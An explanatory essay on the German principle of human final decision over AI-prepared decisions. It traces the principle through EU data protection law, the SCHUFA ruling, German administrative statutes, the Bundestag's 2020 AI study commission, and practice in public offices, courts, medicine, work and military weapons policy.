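# Menschliche Letztentscheidung: the German principle that humans keep the final decision on AI

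## What the principle requires and the law it grew from

*Menschliche Letztentscheidung*, German for "human final decision", is the principle that a person must make any consequential decision that an AI system has prepared. It is more a policy principle than a legal rule, and no German statute states it in general terms. It appears in the 2020 report of the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, and in German policy on public offices, courts, medicine, work and weapons. The law behind it is older and less uniform. European data protection law has restricted purely automated decisions since 1995, while German administrative law permits them for some official notices and not for others.

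### One application, handled three ways

A final decision (*Letztentscheidung*) is the act that settles a case with effect for the person concerned, after whoever performs it has considered any machine output. Take a woman who applies for housing benefit. The office runs her papers through a system that works out whether she qualifies and for how much. What settles her case is the official notice, which she can challenge and which becomes binding if she does not. The office can produce that notice in three ways:

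- Automatic notice: the system issues the notice and no official opens the file.
- Rubber stamp: an official signs whatever the system recommends.
- Examined case: an official reads the file, weighs the recommendation and can depart from it.

The automatic notice fails the principle and the examined case meets it. The rubber stamp is harder to classify. A named official has signed the letter and could in theory have refused, which offers some protection, since even a hurried signatory may stop a payment of €40,000 a month. But the official has considered nothing, and the content of the decision was complete before it reached the desk, so under the definition above the decision is automated despite the signature. Many real offices will fall somewhere between the rubber stamp and the examined case. An official who has ninety seconds per file, or who must justify to a supervisor every departure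 from the recommendation but no agreement with it, has less freedom to depart from it in practice than on paper.

Final responsibility (*Letztverantwortung*) differs from the final decision because it lies with whoever must answer for the outcome. The authority answers for a wrong notice in all three arrangements, including the one with no official, and an official who only rubber-stamps a result may have to answer for a decision she never really made. So a minister who promises that responsibility will stay with people is promising less than a human final decision.

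Human oversight is a wider concept, because staff who monitor error rates, pull out odd cases and can switch the system off may oversee it very well without ever seeing this woman's file. With a right to review, a person does look at her file, but only after the decision and only if she asks. She has to spot the mistake and object in time, normally within a month, so an applicant who assumes the computer was right never receives a human decision.

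### Automated decisions in data protection law

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive set the first Europe-wide limit on automated decisions. Member states had to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness or reliability. The right did not cover a cash machine refusing a withdrawal because the account is empty, since the machine does not evaluate the person. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that a machine's output looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, which researchers now call automation bias. The directive allowed exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts and for decisions that a statute authorised.

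Germany wrote this rule into section 6a of its Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) in 2001. In 2009 the Bundestag added a sentence stating that a decision counts as exclusively automated, in particular, where no natural person has assessed the content and decided on that basis, so a signature alone was not enough. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held in 2014, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that scoring fell outside section 6a where the score only informed a final decision that a person still had to take. The 2009 sentence lapsed with the rest of the old act when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018.

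The central provision is now Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had to assert this right or whether Article 22 banned such decisions outright. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it.

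It has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human need not make the final decision, but the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention on request, express her point of view and contest the result. The CJEU requires the same minimum of any national law that authorises automation.

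The word "solely" matters because a process that involves a person can fall entirely outside Article 22. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture or rubber stamp. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who looks at all the relevant data. The guidance does not bind courts, though, and it gives no figure for how much examination is enough.

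### What German authorities may automate

German authorities rely on the exception for decisions that a statute authorises. The selection from the Study Commission's report published by its members Schröder and Röspel (2020) lists three provisions that define this area. All three have been in force in their present form since 2017.

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) is the general rule. An authority may issue a notice entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code (SGB X) covers social benefits, including the housing benefit in the example. It allows an automatic notice unless something in the case gives reason for an official to handle it, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure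 would miss. If the woman notes that her flatmate moved out last week, the office cannot ignore it. Section 155 of the Fiscal Code (AO) sets similar rules for tax assessments. If a taxpayer uses the free-text field of the return to explain something the standard boxes do not cover, the case goes to an official.

These rules rest on the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions. In a bound decision, the law fixes the result once certain facts are established. German statutes signal this with wording such as *muss* ("must") or *ist zu* ("is to be"). Housing benefit is a bound decision. Household size, income and rent go into a statutory formula, and an applicant who meets the conditions is entitled to the resulting amount. In a discretionary decision, the law gives the official a choice, usually with the word *kann* ("may"), and the official has to give reasons for it. Whether a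 job centre takes over someone's rent arrears is normally a discretionary decision. An official who exercises discretion has to weigh the particular person's circumstances, which does not happen when programmers fix a rule in advance for everyone.

Only section 35a explicitly excludes discretionary decisions from full automation. Social and tax law allow full automation only if nothing in the case calls for an official, and a discretionary case normally does call for one. The Study Commission read the law as a whole to permit full automation only for bound decisions, and only where a statute expressly allows it.

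An automatic housing benefit notice can therefore be lawful, and German administration has no general requirement that a human make the final decision. The weakness of the dividing line is that it depends on the legal consequence, not on how difficult the facts are. Housing benefit is a bound decision even when the amount depends on whether two people who live together are a couple or just share the rent, which somebody has to judge. In 2019, a media scholar at Paderborn University made a related point about courts, in reactions collected in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, that applying statutes is not simply a matter of deriving results from fixed rules and takes a good deal of social and historical knowledge. The same is true of some benefit files. The clause in section 31a about cases that need an official is supposed to catch them, but it works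 only if the system or the applicant flags the problem.

### Dignity and judicial review

The deeper argument for the principle usually rests on two articles of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Under Article 1 human dignity is inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court has long taken this to mean that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. Defenders of the principle argue that an automated system sorts an applicant into a group of people with similar data and treats her according to that group's average outcome. In their view, if no one with power over the result can hear how she differs from the group, the state has treated her as a mere object.

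This argument is too broad as a general rule. German tax offices have issued computer-calculated assessments for decades, and few people would call a correct one an affront to their dignity. A human official who reads the answer off a table without looking up does not obviously treat a person better. The argument is much stronger when the output is a judgment about someone, such as whether they are reliable or likely to cheat, than when it is a sum calculated from their rent. The 1995 directive made roughly the same distinction.

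Article 19(4) gives a narrower ground for the principle. Anyone whose rights a public authority violates can go to court, and the courts have to be able to review what the authority did. When judges review a discretionary decision, they check whether the authority recognized that it had a choice and what considerations it relied on, rather than making the choice again. They therefore need to know those considerations. The Study Commission concluded that a system opaque to outsiders cannot make such decisions.

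This ground protects intelligible reasons rather than human decisions as such, so an old-fashioned expert system, which applies written rules one after another, could satisfy it. A learning system might too if researchers made its workings clear enough. Klimczak, Kusche and colleagues, in *Menschliche und maschinelle Entscheidungsrationalität* (2019), accept that nobody can interpret the workings of a large neural network, even though anyone could recalculate every step. But they add that people readily explain their own decisions, and that these explanations may have little to do with how the decisions came about. The usual legal answer, a fair one, is that a court reviews the reasons the authority has committed itself to, whatever the official was thinking. However, that answer would also cover an official who signs reasons drafted by a machine. Better explanations of machine decisions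 could therefore one day remove Article 19(4) as a reason to require a human final decision, leaving dignity as the remaining ground.

### When the score is the decision

The CJEU considered rubber-stamping in a commercial case. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay by assigning them to groups with comparable characteristics. OQ asked the company for her data and wanted some entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

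The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the European Court of Justice in October 2021. It asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's defence amounted to an appeal to the human final decision. On this view, the score was only preparation for a decision that someone at the bank made. The German Federal Court of Justice had accepted similar reasoning in 2014, but the CJEU rejected it on 7 December 2023, finding that all three conditions of Article 22 were met. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The scoring was plainly automated. It also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found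 that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a determining role, establishing it is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic involved to OQ, and the bank, which would have to, would generally not have the information.

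The Luxembourg judges did not rule that credit scoring is unlawful. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplies an exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already voiced serious doubts about the obvious candidate, section 31 of the current BDSG, because it regulates how firms use a score, not how agencies produce one.

The CJEU's reasoning is important for the principle because the court looked at what the bank did with the score, not at who had the power to decide. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that even if bank staff were involved, they were following the score for almost all credit decisions, and that was enough. A benefits office where officials routinely approve the system's output is in a very similar position. The parallel isn't perfect, since the system and the official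 belong to the same authority there and the information gap does not arise, but the judges' concern about circumvention readily applies.

A harder case is the conscientious official who examines every file and still agrees with the system 97 times in 100. Her agreement rate may be the same as that of a colleague who signs without checking. She may be deferring to the system, or the system may simply be good at assessing housing benefit claims. The ruling provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

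### Oversight under the AI Act, and the law in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 instead obliges companies to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements don't oblige a person to decide each case. The list of high-risk uses includes systems with which authorities grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the legislators evidently expected some systems to make these decisions. An office could run the automatic notice and comply with Article 14, provided that trained staff can watch, overrule and halt it, although it would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 comes close to requiring a human final decision only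 for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not yet apply to the benefits office. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties days before they were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

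Article 22 is under negotiation as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, which would have rewritten the article to state when automated decisions are allowed, with the stated aim of legal certainty. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this abandons the general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) likewise saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for clarification.

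Member states have partly reversed the proposed changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from an early compromise in the Council, where the governments negotiate. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it keeps one loosening from the original proposal, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision just as well. That would matter a great deal to banks and insurers but change little for the housing benefit office, whose permission to automate comes from statute.

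The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has settled its own position. Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

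## What the Bundestag's AI commission wrote in 2020

The Bundestag set up its Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 26 June 2018 to examine AI's effects on society and recommend what legislators should do about them. A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) prepares parliament for a complicated subject. It can propose laws, but neither parliament nor the government has to follow its advice. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten*, such commissions have been writing about information technology for forty years, and about AI from early on. The AI commission held 94 plenary and project group meetings and published its report on 28 October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. The report has about 800 pages, including a general part and chapters from six project groups on business, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Members attached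 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*) and six replies to them.

The page references below come from Schröder and Röspel's reprinted selection of passages from the commission's report. Both sat on the commission, Schröder as an expert from the services union ver.di and Röspel as the lead member for the Social Democrats (SPD). They left the wording unchanged but chose passages based on relevance to working life, usefulness to unions and, as they openly say, Schröder's personal preferences.

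### The passage on page 138

The business group used the words "Letztentscheidung und Letztverantwortung des Menschen", the final decision and final responsibility of humans, in an imagined description of Germany in 2030. In this scenario, German-made AI has become a trademark, and buyers can compare AI products through benchmarking systems. Companies have set their own ethical rules. They tell customers when they are talking to an AI system, assess consequences, and have adopted guiding ideas on the human final decision. Every company in the DAX and MDAX, the stock indices that cover about 90 of Germany's largest listed firms, has declared that it complies.

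These rules are modeled on the German Corporate Governance Code. Listed companies may depart from that code's recommendations, but they must state each year whether they follow them and explain any departures. The commission actually suggested such a code for AI, covering both authorities and companies (p. 86), but it left the content to the groups that would draft it. The human final decision appears only in the imagined version of the code on page 138. That page therefore does not propose a statute, and an applicant rejected by a bank could not invoke it.

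The meaning of the sentence is slightly uncertain. As Schröder and Röspel print it, the guiding ideas concern the "Diskriminierungsfreiheit der Letztentscheidung", literally the final decision's freedom from discrimination. On that reading, the code would presuppose that a human makes the final decision and would call for that decision to be fair. It is more likely that a comma is missing and that non-discrimination, final decision and final responsibility are separate items. Either way, the passage does not specify which decisions a human must have the final say on.

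### Only a human can bear responsibility

The commission's ethical premise, on page 79, is that machines are becoming more capable and moving into human domains but not becoming more responsible, because only a human can bear responsibility. The commission also warned against reading too much into words like "learning" and "judging" when people apply them to software. Autonomy and responsibility are among the eight principles it considered especially important. It cited a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, in which responsibility came up in 60, freedom and autonomy in 34, and dignity, the starting point of the German constitutional argument, in 13.

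This premise supports final responsibility better than it supports a final decision. If only people can be responsible, somebody has to answer for every automatic notice, but that could be the head of the office, who approved the system and never sees a file. The case for a human final decision also needs the plausible claim that people should answer only for what they have decided themselves. The law often doesn't follow that rule. Employers answer for mistakes by their staff, and manufacturers for defective products, without having decided anything about the case in question.

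In its chapter on work, the commission separated the final decision from final responsibility. It demanded clear responsibility for risks and damage from AI systems and added that nobody may shift this responsibility onto the system, its users or other people affected (p. 328). A clerk who works with the system and signs the result is presumably one of those users, so she would make the final decision while her employer kept final responsibility. This protects her sensibly, but it means that the decision and the responsibility, which page 138 joins with an "und", may fall on different people.

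### Jobs, patients and weapons

The clearest recommendation concerns employment. The Bundestag's English summary (2020) calls for ensuring "that humans continue to decide on personnel matters". This applies to the present rather than to an imagined 2030, but it doesn't specify at what stage a person has to decide. If software discards 900 of 1,000 applications and a manager chooses from the other 100, a human has picked the new employee without anyone considering the 900 applicants the software rejected.

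The commission cited a survey in which 53 percent of working people would accept autonomous computer decisions in spell-checking, but only 6 percent in the preselection of job applicants. But it did not try to rule the practice out. It listed AI support in choosing applicants as both an opportunity, because it might make workforces more diverse, and a risk, because unbalanced data could lead to discrimination.

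Its other proposals for the workplace would give people control earlier in the process. The division of tasks between people and AI should leave meaningful room for human decisions (p. 340), and employees and their works councils should help set a system's goals and configuration before anyone uses it (pp. 330f.). That would have been a considerable change, since only 9 percent of employee representatives in a 2019 ver.di survey said they were fully involved in planning AI, and another 23 percent said they were partially involved. Early influence may well achieve more than a final decision, because a works council that gets a bad selection criterion removed helps every later applicant, while a manager who makes the final decisions can only correct one case at a time.

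According to the Bundestag's interim summary, *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the work group left so much to employers and unions because AI changes too fast and has too many uses for detailed legislation. It said lawmakers should concentrate on the general framework. Only 6 percent of companies in Germany used AI at the time.

The commission was reserved about the principle in medicine, where one might expect it to be strongest. The health group's interim summary, which the Bundestag dated 18 December 2019 and which gives the majority view, records agreement that the human being should remain at the centre. But for software that looks for cancer in medical images, it lists the doctor's continued involvement in diagnosis as an open question, alongside reliability and liability. On nursing, it says that quality of care, not cost pressure, should determine whether and how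 systems take on tasks autonomously or together with a professional, which allows for some tasks to be done without a professional.

None of the health group's ten main recommendations in the final report requires a doctor to make the final decision. They include AI expertise in all health professions and a right for patients to decide against the use of AI (pp. 248f.). That right protects the patient's own decision, but a refusal must not burden the health system with disproportionate extra costs or put other patients at a disadvantage. Once a hospital has organised its work around an AI system, treatment without it will probably cost more, so the right could shrink as AI becomes normal.

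The group on the state agreed that the international community should outlaw (*ächten*) lethal autonomous weapons, but disagreed on whether negotiators should aim for a ban (p. 194). This matters because states can outlaw a weapon in a political declaration, while a treaty ban binds those who join it. The lack of a generally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon made the discussion harder.

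### Learning systems in public offices

The commission wrote in more detail about public administration, though not very consistently. It excluded learning systems from discretionary decisions for as long as outsiders cannot follow their reasoning (pp. 76f.). On page 201 it went further, writing that there is "at the moment" no way to use AI with a learning component where an authority has to explain and justify a decision or has discretion. Taken literally, this would rule out such AI for most written notices, including many bound decisions, because German authorities generally have to give reasons for those as well.

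Two pages later, however, the commission wrote in its list of goals that AI could issue notices on its own or make recommendations, depending on how much room the rules leave, to relieve officials and give them more time for personal advice (p. 203). It had said earlier that "AI system" would mean a learning system (p. 50), so it presumably was not thinking only of software with fixed rules. The most likely explanation is that page 201 describes the technology of 2020 and page 203 what members hoped for later. These passages do not permanently reserve decisions for people, and if this explanation is right, the commission's objection to AI that decides alone was mostly technical and would lapse once a learning system could show its reasons.

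The commission also limited its subject to narrow systems that were already in use or realistic within a few years (p. 50). It thought machines were very unlikely to come close to human abilities in the short or medium term. The commission was writing two years before ChatGPT, so its members probably did not have in mind an official who has a chatbot draft both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

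### The doubt about officials

The most important passage for the principle opens the state group's list of recommendations on page 198. The commission wrote that nobody had established what influence AI recommendations have on the final decision that a human then makes. It considered it doubtful whether, and to what extent, officials contradict a recommendation in their everyday work and so help to avoid errors. It therefore called for research into the sociological and psychological effects of such recommendations on people's autonomy in deciding, and added that AI systems should always leave individual autonomy intact.

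Much of the practical case for a human final decision depends on whether officials catch the machine's errors. If they rarely do, the office is relying on a check it does not have, and the applicant may trust the notice more than she should because a person signed it. Elsewhere, the commission treated decision support as the cautious way to use AI. The business group wrote that a system's opacity can be a reason not to use it, or to use it only within narrow limits to support a person (p. 128). But decision support is cautious only if the person will resist a bad recommendation, and the state group did not know whether officials would.

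The commission proposed one remedy that could start before any research was finished. It said that officials who use algorithmic systems for decisions that could do more than trivial harm must learn how machine learning works in general, and that its results are statistical and need interpretation (p. 198). Such training should help officials who have time to think about a file, but it will probably do little for those who have only ninety seconds.

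### When a recommendation may need a statute

The commission drew a legal conclusion from the same uncertainty (pp. 76f.). No statute regulated AI that merely helps an official to prepare a notice. Whether there has to be one depends on a rule that German lawyers derive from Article 20(3) of the Basic Law, the *Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*, under which the state needs a basis in statute before it may burden people. Applied to the housing benefit office, the argument has four steps:

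1. The office already has a statutory basis for refusing an application. It needs another one for the AI system only if the use of AI is itself a burden on the applicant.
2. The use of AI could be a burden if it restricts the official's freedom to decide.
3. The more clearly research can show that officials typically follow the recommendation, the more the recommendation itself counts as a burden.
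4. Whether legislators have to regulate decision support therefore depends largely on what that research finds.

This argument is clever because it means an office could not avoid the question of a statutory basis simply by putting an official's name under the system's output. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly three years later, under data protection law, when it treated SCHUFA's score as the decision because the bank almost always followed it.

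The second step is open to the objection that the official's autonomy belongs to her job and is not a right of the applicant. Ministries routinely restrict it with internal guidelines, normally without a special statute, and nobody thinks that every guideline burdens the citizen. The commission would need to explain why an AI recommendation is different. A plausible answer is that a court can read a guideline and officials must be able to depart from it in unusual cases, whereas nobody can read the pattern that a learning system has picked up from its data. But then the real problem is the system's opacity, and an intelligible system might not need a statute even if officials always followed it.

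An official who agrees with the system at a high rate may be deferring to it, or the system may usually be right. To find out which, researchers would have to compare her with colleagues who see no recommendation, or insert wrong recommendations and count how many she rejects. They would also need the authority's cooperation, since applicants know only their own files. The authority has little reason to help, because if researchers found that its staff nearly always agree with the system, it could lack a sufficient legal basis for using the system.

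### Dissent and reception

Röspel (2020) wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, on the day of publication, that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. The Bundestag's summary mentions two dissents. Members from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and several experts dissented from the chapter on data. Two members from the Left Party and the expert Florian Butollo dissented from the chapter on business and work. That chapter contains the sentence on personnel decisions, but the title of their opinion does not mention that sentence. The disagreement over a weapons ban is closer to a dispute about how binding the principle should be.

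From the union side, Schröder used a traffic-light system to score the report against 21 ver.di demands. He gave 15 green lights, four yellow and two red, with the red ones for whistleblower protection and state-funded part-time training. The demands he considered met included that nobody may misuse AI to disguise human responsibility, that machines must never give people orders, and that autonomous weapons must be banned. The green light for the weapons ban is generous, given that members could not agree on one. The green light on orders may also be generous, since the closest support in his and Röspel's selection is another vision of 2030, in which machines that direct people have failed to catch on at work (p. 310).

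Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2020), also praised the report, calling it a mammoth work and a lasting work of reference. When the Bundestag debated the interim report a year earlier, Berg wanted to start on its proposals the next day and named those on health first, according to Bitkom (2019). A commentary in the journal *Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management* has a more worried title, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie und persönliche Freiheit?* ("Is artificial intelligence (AI) a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom?").

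In a parliamentary question that the Bundestag (2020) printed in April with the government's answer, some members urged the government to act on the commission's recommendations immediately, before others created conditions that might harm the common good. In October, the month the commission's report appeared, the Bundestag's president asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. The council's central question was whether people gain or lose authorship and room for action when they delegate tasks to machines. The commission had wanted researchers to answer much the same question about officials.

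## Where German institutions apply the principle and where they suspend it

German institutions apply the principle of human final decision unevenly. How strictly they apply it depends more on the time available than on how serious the decision is. German rules often require a person to decide cases that can wait a month, but when a decision must be made within a second, they usually involve a person at an earlier stage instead. A dog owner in Kiel may therefore have a stronger right to a human decision about her dog tax than a pedestrian has to one about whether a driverless bus brakes.

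### Public offices

The *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, from the federal digital ministry (BMDS), give federal offices guidance on using AI and leave the head of each authority to decide which systems staff may use. Officials cannot hand responsibility for a decision to an AI system, but how closely a person must examine the result depends on the risk. In some cases, staff may need to trace and assess every result and all the factors behind it. The weakest form of oversight in the guidelines is that somebody can switch the system off at any time. Final responsibility therefore always stays with a human, but the guidelines only sometimes require a human to make the final decision. A footnote describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a binding right to a *menschliche Letztentscheidung*, which overstates the right because the article has exceptions.

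The guidelines also ask staff to be open about their use of AI. According to a parliamentary question the Bundestag published in 2026, the digital ministry had not separately told newspaper editors that AI was used in its minister's guest articles, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* removed one from its website. The questioners could cite only a recommendation, not a binding rule.

Schleswig-Holstein regulates this through binding law, the IT Deployment Act (*IT-Einsatz-Gesetz*) of March 2022, which the legislature amended in December 2023. The committee version that the Landtag printed before the vote bars authorities from using data-driven systems to issue notices that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. A notice that breaks this ban is void. This is unusually harsh, because a flawed notice in Germany normally stands until somebody challenges it. The act also bars such systems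 from judging people's personality or work performance, and from any use of direct force against life and limb.

For other notices, the act sorts systems into three levels. At level 1, an employee decides whether to use the system and whether to accept its result. A level 2 system handles a task permanently and decides foreseeable cases alone, while a level 3 system also decides unforeseen ones. Suppose a level 2 system sends the dog owner in Kiel a tax notice:

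1. The notice has to tell her that a system handled the case, at which level, and how she can object to that. Without this information it is void.
2. Within a month, she can demand free of charge that a person review the decision. The act calls this a *KI-Rüge*, an AI objection.
3. The original notice then counts as never delivered, and only a natural person may issue a new one.
4. That person must also check the information the system prepared, so copying the old result is not enough.

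This is about as close as German law comes to a right to a human final decision, though the owner has to ask for it. She can no longer use the AI objection once she files an ordinary legal remedy against the notice.

The larger gap is at level 1, where people cannot object because an employee has supposedly already made the decision. Land Schleswig-Holstein's *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens* (2023) put ChatGPT at this level. That made sense for a tool that staff consult when they choose to, but an official can now have a chatbot draft the whole notice, including the reasons, and sign it. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides from a German e-government network, lists a complete draft notice among the uses that replace a decision, because AI output steers the result more the closer its use is to the issuing of a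 notice. On that view, the dog owner loses her right to object when an official decides with a recommendation in hand, which is the arrangement the Study Commission had doubts about.

If the notice involves discretion, the ban might still help. It covers the use of AI in "issuing" such a notice, and a strict court could read this to include drafting. A more lenient court would say the official issued the notice and the chatbot only helped.

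Governments mostly want more automation. The coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD that took office in 2025 aims for an "administrative revolution" using AI, as the questioners in another Bundestag paper noted. In a further question, printed in 2026, members objected that AI in the federal administration is more than a technical matter and affects the foundations of the rule of law.

Schleswig-Holstein's state government introduced a bill in March 2026 to promote fully digital and automated procedures (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung*, 2026). Authorities would have to offer practically all services electronically by 2028. The bill would rename the IT Deployment Act and link it to the EU's AI Act, but it would not change the ban on automated discretion or the AI objection. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2026) sent the bill to committee on 19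 March, and the digital policy association D64 (2026) welcomed its aims in a comment of 2 July.

The Greens in Hesse copied the AI objection into their own bill. One expert told the Hessischer Landtag (2025) that the objection would be new to administrative procedure in Hesse and that it addresses the GDPR's requirement for suitable safeguards.

### Courts

Article 92 of the Basic Law entrusts judicial power to the judges, and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. Neither article mentions machines, but German lawyers generally conclude that a judge has to be a human being. One reason is that if software decided cases, the ministry that bought it and the company that trained it would gain an influence over judgments that Article 97 denies them. The rule is constitutional, so no ordinary statute could set it aside.

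A working group's paper on AI for the 2022 meeting of Germany's higher court presidents rejected a robot judge on constitutional grounds but supported AI as an assistant. Courts have tried such assistants in mass litigation. In Stuttgart, a system called OLGA sorted appeals in diesel emissions cases by their features. In Frankfurt, a system called Frauke suggested text modules for judgments on delayed flights, and the judge chose which modules to use and signed the judgment.

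Judicial independence also makes it hard for a ministry to police how judges use AI. In a 2025 reply about chat systems at a court, Schleswig-Holstein pointed to a data protection officer and the judges' duty of confidentiality, but otherwise cited Article 97 and left it to the judges to obey the law in their work. The constitution therefore leaves open how much of a judgment a chatbot may write, even though it settles who must judge. A judge who signs machine-written reasons without much thought is probably harder to supervise than a clerk who does the same, although the losing party can often appeal.

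Courts also have a fully automatic procedure. When a creditor applies for a payment order (*Mahnbescheid*), the Code of Civil Procedure allows a computer to process the application. The court doesn't examine whether the debt exists, and it tells the debtor so in the order. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge. If she doesn't respond, the creditor can obtain an enforceable title. Few people regard this as a breach of Article 92 of the Basic Law, presumably because the order isn't presented as a ruling, but for a debtor who doesn't open her post, the result is much the same as a judgment.

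### Medicine

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) accepts AI as support for doctors but opposes it as a replacement. Its ethics commission argued in 2021 that doctors remain responsible for diagnosis, for deciding whether a treatment is indicated and for the treatment itself, and that they cannot pass this responsibility to a decision support system. These statements are advisory, but the professional codes of the 17 state medical chambers are binding and prohibit doctors from taking instructions on medical decisions from non-doctors. That rule was written with hospital managers in mind, but it fits software reasonably well.

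The Radiation Protection Act gives a human the final decision on whether to X-ray a patient. Nobody may take the X-ray until a doctor with the relevant qualification has decided that the benefit outweighs the risk in that particular case. No comparably precise general rule covers how the image is then interpreted, for example when software marks a shadow on the lung and a radiologist has to say what it is. At that stage, the Civil Code requires treatment that meets accepted professional standards. If good software becomes part of those standards, a doctor who overrules it may have to justify the decision more thoroughly than one who follows it.

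Medicine also suspends the principle when a doctor would arrive too late. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock automatically. The cardiologist decides beforehand, by implanting the device and setting its thresholds, and nobody seriously wants her to approve each shock.

### Work

Unions want people to decide on hiring and dismissal, and German labour law meets this demand only in part. An employer has to give notice of dismissal on paper with a handwritten signature, since the Civil Code excludes the electronic form. Where there is a works council, the employer must hear it first, or the dismissal is void. An algorithm therefore can't dismiss anyone in Germany by itself, but it can still pick the person, because a signature doesn't show that the signer made the choice.

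Works councils have more influence over the system than over the single case. Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has mentioned AI expressly:

- The employer must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI.
- The council can call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.
- Guidelines for selecting staff need the council's consent, even if AI draws them up.

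The council's strongest power comes from older provisions, which give it a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. In January 2024, however, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from allowing ChatGPT, because staff used private accounts in their browsers and the employer had no access to the data. In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the council can also refuse consent to a hiring, but only on grounds listed in the act. These include a breach of the agreed selection guidelines, but not the fact that a machine chose the candidate.

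None of this helps rejected applicants much, or employees in the many firms without a works council. They have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The clearest rule covers a small group, people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

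### Weapons

BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an internal framework valid since 9 April, sets out the Defence Ministry's current position. It appears to adopt the principle in full, with people keeping control over critical decisions and AI supporting them without deciding autonomously. A footnote applies this to personnel management as well as to the battlefield.

A page later, the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires them to. The interaction needed depends on the situation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Control then consists largely of what people do in advance. They test the weapon, understand how it behaves, and set its rules of engagement and the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area.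 They also bear responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violation of humanitarian law.

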